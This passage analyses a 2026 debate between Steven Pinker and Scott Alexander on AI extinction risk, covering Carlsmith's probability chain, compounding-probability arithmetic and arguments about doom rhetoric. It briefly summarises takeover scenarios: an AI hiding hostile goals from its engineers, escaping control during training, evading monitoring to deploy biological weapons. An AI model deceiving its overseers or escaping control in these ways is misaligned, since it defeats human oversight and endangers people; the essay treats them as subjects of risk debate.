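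Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI reached fewer people than either but was the most useful for locating the disagreement. Carlsmith gave each of his six steps a probability that assumes the earlier steps are true:

| Step | Probability of the step | Probability of the chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced, planning AI becomes possible by 2070 | 65 per cent | 65 per cent |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80 per cent | 52 per cent |
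| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65 per cent | 14 per cent |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40 per cent | 5 per cent |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent | 5 per cent |

The two lowest figures concern how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a system that had gone wrong, which are roughly premises 2 and 4 of the core argument. Outside reviewers then gave their own figures for the same steps. David Thorstad's total was far less than one in a thousand, and Soares's was more than 75 per cent. Critics and advocates could therefore use the report to see where they differed, but not to settle who was right. Carlsmith later took a job at Anthropic, where he works on alignment, as he mentions in *Video and transcript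 of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025).

MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). The institute argues that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, that superintelligent systems are very likely to pursue goals and to pursue the wrong ones, and that building them would be lethally dangerous. It expects human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods, but thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent this.

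In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, complain that such variety makes the case hard to answer because "there is no standard argument to respond to" (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They have a point, since refuting MIRI's near-certainty does not refute Carlsmith's estimate of one chance in twenty. But each of these texts sets out its premises plainly enough for a critic to pick one and reply to it.

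Tone also affected what the answers achieved. One commenter on *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, admired how Torres had traced Pinker's quotations to their sources but thought the critique too uncharitable to persuade the public. The commenter suggested inviting Pinker onto a friendly podcast, saying he was "(mostly) on our side". Alexander took a different approach seven years later.

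### The challenge and the refusal

On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. He offered to debate Pinker anywhere, at any time. According to Pinker, money would be at stake. Alexander said he had never debated in public before. Podcasters and debating societies sent him many offers to host.

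Pinker replied on 26 September with an open letter in the online magazine Quillette. He called the challenge a duel and chose to "delope", or fire into the ground to end the quarrel. He argued that formal debates reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and bring out people's urge to dominate, and that their results depend on who buys a ticket. His only one had been the 2015 Munk Debate on whether humanity's best days lie ahead, in which he and the writer Matt Ridley faced Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Pinker wrote that Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he did not think anyone had learned much. He added that any wager with Alexander should be over a prediction that people can check, not an audience's opinion.

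The 2023 Munk Debate on AI supports Pinker's objections, because its audience voted on a resolution without a probability or a date, and the winning margin could easily have been chance. But most of these objections are to the vote and the two-sided format. Pinker had already discussed AI at length with Russell and with David Deutsch in recorded conversations that nobody scored. A similar conversation with Alexander would have avoided most of what he disliked. It would also have let either man ask again when an answer missed the point, which open letters don't allow because the writer chooses which points to answer.

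### Did Pinker attack the worriers' character?

Alexander also accused Pinker of arguing unfairly. In a second post on 20 September, he wrote that Pinker's main contributions had been "to say, or to boost other people saying" that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, are untrustworthy because they live "unconventional lifestyles", do not care about AI's present harms, and are paranoid.

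Pinker said the accusation puzzled him. He apologised for any unintended offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and pointed out that he had never publicly disagreed with him, let alone called him names. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

Pinker's denial doesn't fully answer Alexander's complaint, which was about the treatment of a whole group, and partly about other people's remarks that Pinker had passed on. Pinker's own writing gives the complaint some support. In 2015 he attributed fear of AI to the psychology of dominant males. In the 2023 passage that Marginal Revolution reprinted, he wrote that people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which had gone from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy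 with supercomputers". He called this an occupational hazard of a community that prides itself on "raw brainpower".

The clearest example of Pinker questioning a critic's motives is his email about Torres, printed in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). It opened by suggesting that Torres was building a career on warnings about AI and that *Enlightenment Now* threatened that career. Even if that were true, it would have no bearing on whether Pinker had quoted people accurately. The 2023 passage is less personal than it sounds, because the bad habit it describes is stacking one doubtful assumption on another. That is a criticism of an argument, and readers can check whether it is right.

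### The October reply and the November essay

Alexander published his answer on 6 October. He agreed that in-person debates are "confrontational and bad for truth-seeking", but said he had not proposed one to seek the truth. He joked that he had proposed it because California law forbids duels. He considered Pinker's public writing about AI "dishonorable", and his real aim was to read Pinker's sentences aloud to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each one.

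After that admission, Pinker's refusal looks more reasonable. An author should answer for what he has written, but few people would agree to an event whose organiser hopes to see them uncomfortable. Alexander nevertheless did what the letter had asked. He addressed Pinker's four arguments in order, starting with the one about intelligence, and then turned to the question of honour.

Pinker's rejoinder appeared in Quillette on 23 November. He used Alexander's question, "Really? Really?", as the heading of the first part and asked it about *AI 2027*, the forecast Alexander co-wrote. According to the abridged translation on NetEase, he then treated stories of extinction by AI as a literary genre. In one, by Joshua Clymer, a weapon leaves 3 per cent of humanity alive. In another, by Gwern Branwen, an AI escapes during training and the story ends with the launch of the world's remaining nuclear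 missiles. In Yudkowsky's best-known version, the AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the products in a beaker.

Pinker makes one of these forecasts look closer to failure than it was. He writes that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was its authors' most likely year when they published it. But the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. The 2027 in the title is the year AI was to reach the decisive level of ability, and the authors' median estimates even for that were somewhat later.

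On 27 November Shermer released his podcast with Pinker, which he introduced by asking where "precise-sounding estimates of our odds of extinction" come from.

### Long chains and many routes

Pinker's main argument about probability is that extinction requires a long series of events. NetEase gives his six conditions:

1. Somebody builds a truly superhuman AI.
2. It forms the goal, or an intermediate goal, of killing every human being.
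3. It hides this from the engineers who build, test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
4. It obtains the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on islands, in submarines and in bunkers.
5. It overcomes resistance at every stage from governments, armies, health services, other AI systems and everyone who wants to live.
6. It carries out the whole plan perfectly in a world full of surprises.

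To reach Alexander's estimates of one in five to one in three, the six conditions would need an average probability of about 76 to 83 per cent, which Pinker does not find credible.

Two simple formulas apply to arguments of this kind. If every event in a chain must happen, the probabilities multiply:

P(all) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × …

If any one of several independent events is enough, we multiply the chances that each does *not* happen and subtract the result from 1:

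P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) …

The choice between them makes an enormous difference:

| Chance of each event | All of five events must happen | Any one of three events is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 77 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 33 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.001 per cent | 27 per cent |

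The first formula applies to a single detailed story, such as the one in *AI 2027*. Each added detail makes such a story less likely, even if it also makes it more vivid. The second applies to the claim that something will go wrong in one way or another. Pinker collected doom stories to show how outlandish they are, but they also describe several different ways an AI might kill people, and refuting one does not rule out the others.

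But those routes are not independent, because nearly all of them need a superhuman AI that has the wrong goals and has escaped control. A sensible calculation therefore uses both formulas. Suppose the chance of such an AI is 40 per cent, and it would have three separate methods of destroying us, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one method works is 27 per cent, and 40 per cent of that is about 11 per cent. Counting only one method would give 4 per cent, and leaving out the shared stage would give 27 per cent.

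The first formula also requires each probability to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If we give each of Pinker's six conditions an even chance, the result is 1.6 per cent. But Pinker describes the first condition as an AI able to invent airborne nanobacteria, and such an AI would presumably be good at hiding its plans, acquiring weapons and dealing with surprises. If the first two conditions have an even chance and each of the others has an 85 per cent chance once the earlier ones hold, the result is 13 per cent.

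Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages in August 2015, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 per cent. A candidate who has survived four stages is much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove the method wrong, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, but the later stages seem to have had better odds than Silver gave them.

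Pinker's conditions are also stricter than the core argument requires. People could permanently lose control of the future even if no one on a submarine died, and an AI that already ran the factories and armies would not need a perfect plan. But advocates often pass quickly over a problem that his fifth condition describes. Resistance grows once people notice an attack, so an early blunder by one system could make every later attempt harder.

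Multiplying probabilities can also produce a high estimate of extinction risk. In "AI Survival Stories", the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will destroy humanity if they do. They then list four ways one of these premises could be false. A technical barrier might stop progress, people might ban the research, the systems might have goals that spare us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Extinction then requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the risk of extinction is about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of failing, it is 66 per cent. Pinker asks how an AI could succeed at every step towards the same outcome, so people who doubt each step get a low estimate from his approach and a high one from the paper's.

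### What a number for doom means

Pinker also objects to assigning a probability to extinction, as he explained in an essay for The Globe and Mail adapted from *Enlightenment Now*. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so he regards a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 as a measure of someone's confidence. He expects such estimates to be too high, because people overestimate dangers that are easy to imagine and because those who predict disaster sound more serious than those who do not. He called such figures "moods with decimal points" in 2026, as quoted by Robbins.

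In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) makes a similar complaint about the figure of more than 10 per cent that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave after Coxon's resignation. She thinks the number lends scientific authority to an otherwise wild claim. Her article also shows how loosely people handle these figures. It quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then restates it as "by 2030".

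The advocates' own estimates are not very stable. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere that he thinks the risk is over 50 per cent. Alexander gave an estimate of about one in three in 2023, but admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify.

Pinker is therefore right that these are statements of confidence, but a probability for a unique event can't be anything else. He uses one himself when he says that Alexander considers extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. That contest will happen only once, and its odds come from a betting market. The market's odds deserve more trust because bettors lose money when they are wrong and because people can check the market's record over many elections, while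 no one can build up a record of predicting extinctions.

A good forecasting record on other questions is only weak evidence of good judgment about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the proven forecasters who gave AI little chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 also put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among the AI specialists who took part. The forecasters badly underestimated the speed of progress, but we cannot infer from this how wrong they were about its consequences.

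People who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk. "Preposterous" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one, since it could mean one in fifty or one in a billion. In the Globe and Mail essay, Pinker lists only biases that make people too afraid. Other biases make people too complacent, such as the habit of ignoring dangers that have never occurred. The figures are best read as rough estimates. It matters little whether Alexander means 20 or 33 per cent, but a government would have good reason to act differently if the risk were 20 per cent than if it were one in a million.

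### Whether talk of doom does harm

The subtitle of Pinker's September letter says that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Pinker had explained why in the Globe and Mail essay, where he described three kinds of harm.

His best argument is that false alarms can themselves cause catastrophes. Fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which did not exist, set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons justified the invasion of 2003. The argument applies directly to some proposals about AI. In his November essay he cites Yudkowsky, who argued in Time in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war. If the danger is imaginary, that policy would be a terrible mistake. But the historical examples don't show whether it is imaginary, and ignoring a true alarm can also cause a catastrophe. The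 argument is a strong one against drastic measures, but it gives little reason to oppose modest ones such as testing and audits.

The second harm Pinker describes is distraction. He thinks people have a limited supply of money, intelligence and anxiety, and that adding exotic threats leaves less for climate change and nuclear war. Marcus likewise argued in September 2026 that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among ordinary readers in their experiments, though exotic threats might still divert money and legislators' time as Pinker says.

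He thinks the greatest danger is fatalism, because people who believe humanity is finished will see no reason to give up anything to save it. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that, with such bleak prospects, people should put themselves and their families first. The survey is poor support for his conclusion. Nearly 80 per cent of all respondents also agreed that people need to transform their way of life to create a better future, so gloom evidently did not stop them from wanting to act. Caring for one's family in bad times is also natural, and it does not prevent anyone from voting or campaigning.

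Pinker adds that few writers on technological risk think about the psychological effects of their warnings. Torres disputes this with examples of writers who had thought about those effects at length. In the second part of *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres traces Pinker's statistic that a quarter of Australian children expect the world to end before they grow up. Pinker cited a website, which relied on a paper, which relied on another report.

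Events in 2026 do little to support the fatalism argument. The warnings that autumn led mainly to demands for rules, outside audits and slower development, and people who have given up don't make such demands. Despair may still be common among people who didn't post or sign anything.

### Common ground and outside verdicts

Alexander had noted in 2015 how small the practical disagreement could be. In a remark that Russell quotes in *Human Compatible*, he observed that sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and that neither wanted panic or a ban on research, though they stressed different points.

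Some of that agreement survives. In her satire, Robbins has Ayn Rand tell both men that they agree the machine is dangerous, that governments should regulate it and that they should not ban it. But she also says that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Their remedies differ too. She says Alexander favors limits on computing power, while Pinker favors a list of safeguards that includes legal liability.

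Alexander does not want companies to stop on their own. In an article that Decker (2026) summarises in *Three Points About AI Safety*, he argues against the slogan "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", whose supporters want worried companies to halt at once and worried employees to resign. On that question he is closer to Pinker than to some of his allies.

Both arguments are also incomplete. Pinker's six conditions describe an AI that deliberately exterminates everyone, so they do not cover the possibility that people gradually hand over control. Alexander's argument from the steady improvement of the GPT models supports premise 1 but does not show what goals a later model would have.

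Few outsiders have judged the exchange as a whole. Robbins's fictional Rand puts Pinker ahead by two and a half points to one, after deducting half a point for the length of his essay. Robbins is mocking both men and also Rand, who says that people obviously have enough reason to control a machine and calls the rest nonsense. The introduction to the NetEase translation is more sober, and describes the exchange as a disagreement over how to estimate the risk and whether policy should put a hypothetical final disaster or already identifiable dangers first, rather than a quarrel between an optimist and a pessimist.

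Decker, whose post Mechanize sponsored, agrees partly with each. He accepts that an AI might evade monitoring long enough to cause a disaster with biological weapons, and he wants leading companies to spend more on preventing this. But he sees "no realistic path" to AI killing everyone for at least the next three years. That period ends in November 2029, about eight months before the attack in the story that Pinker found hard to believe.
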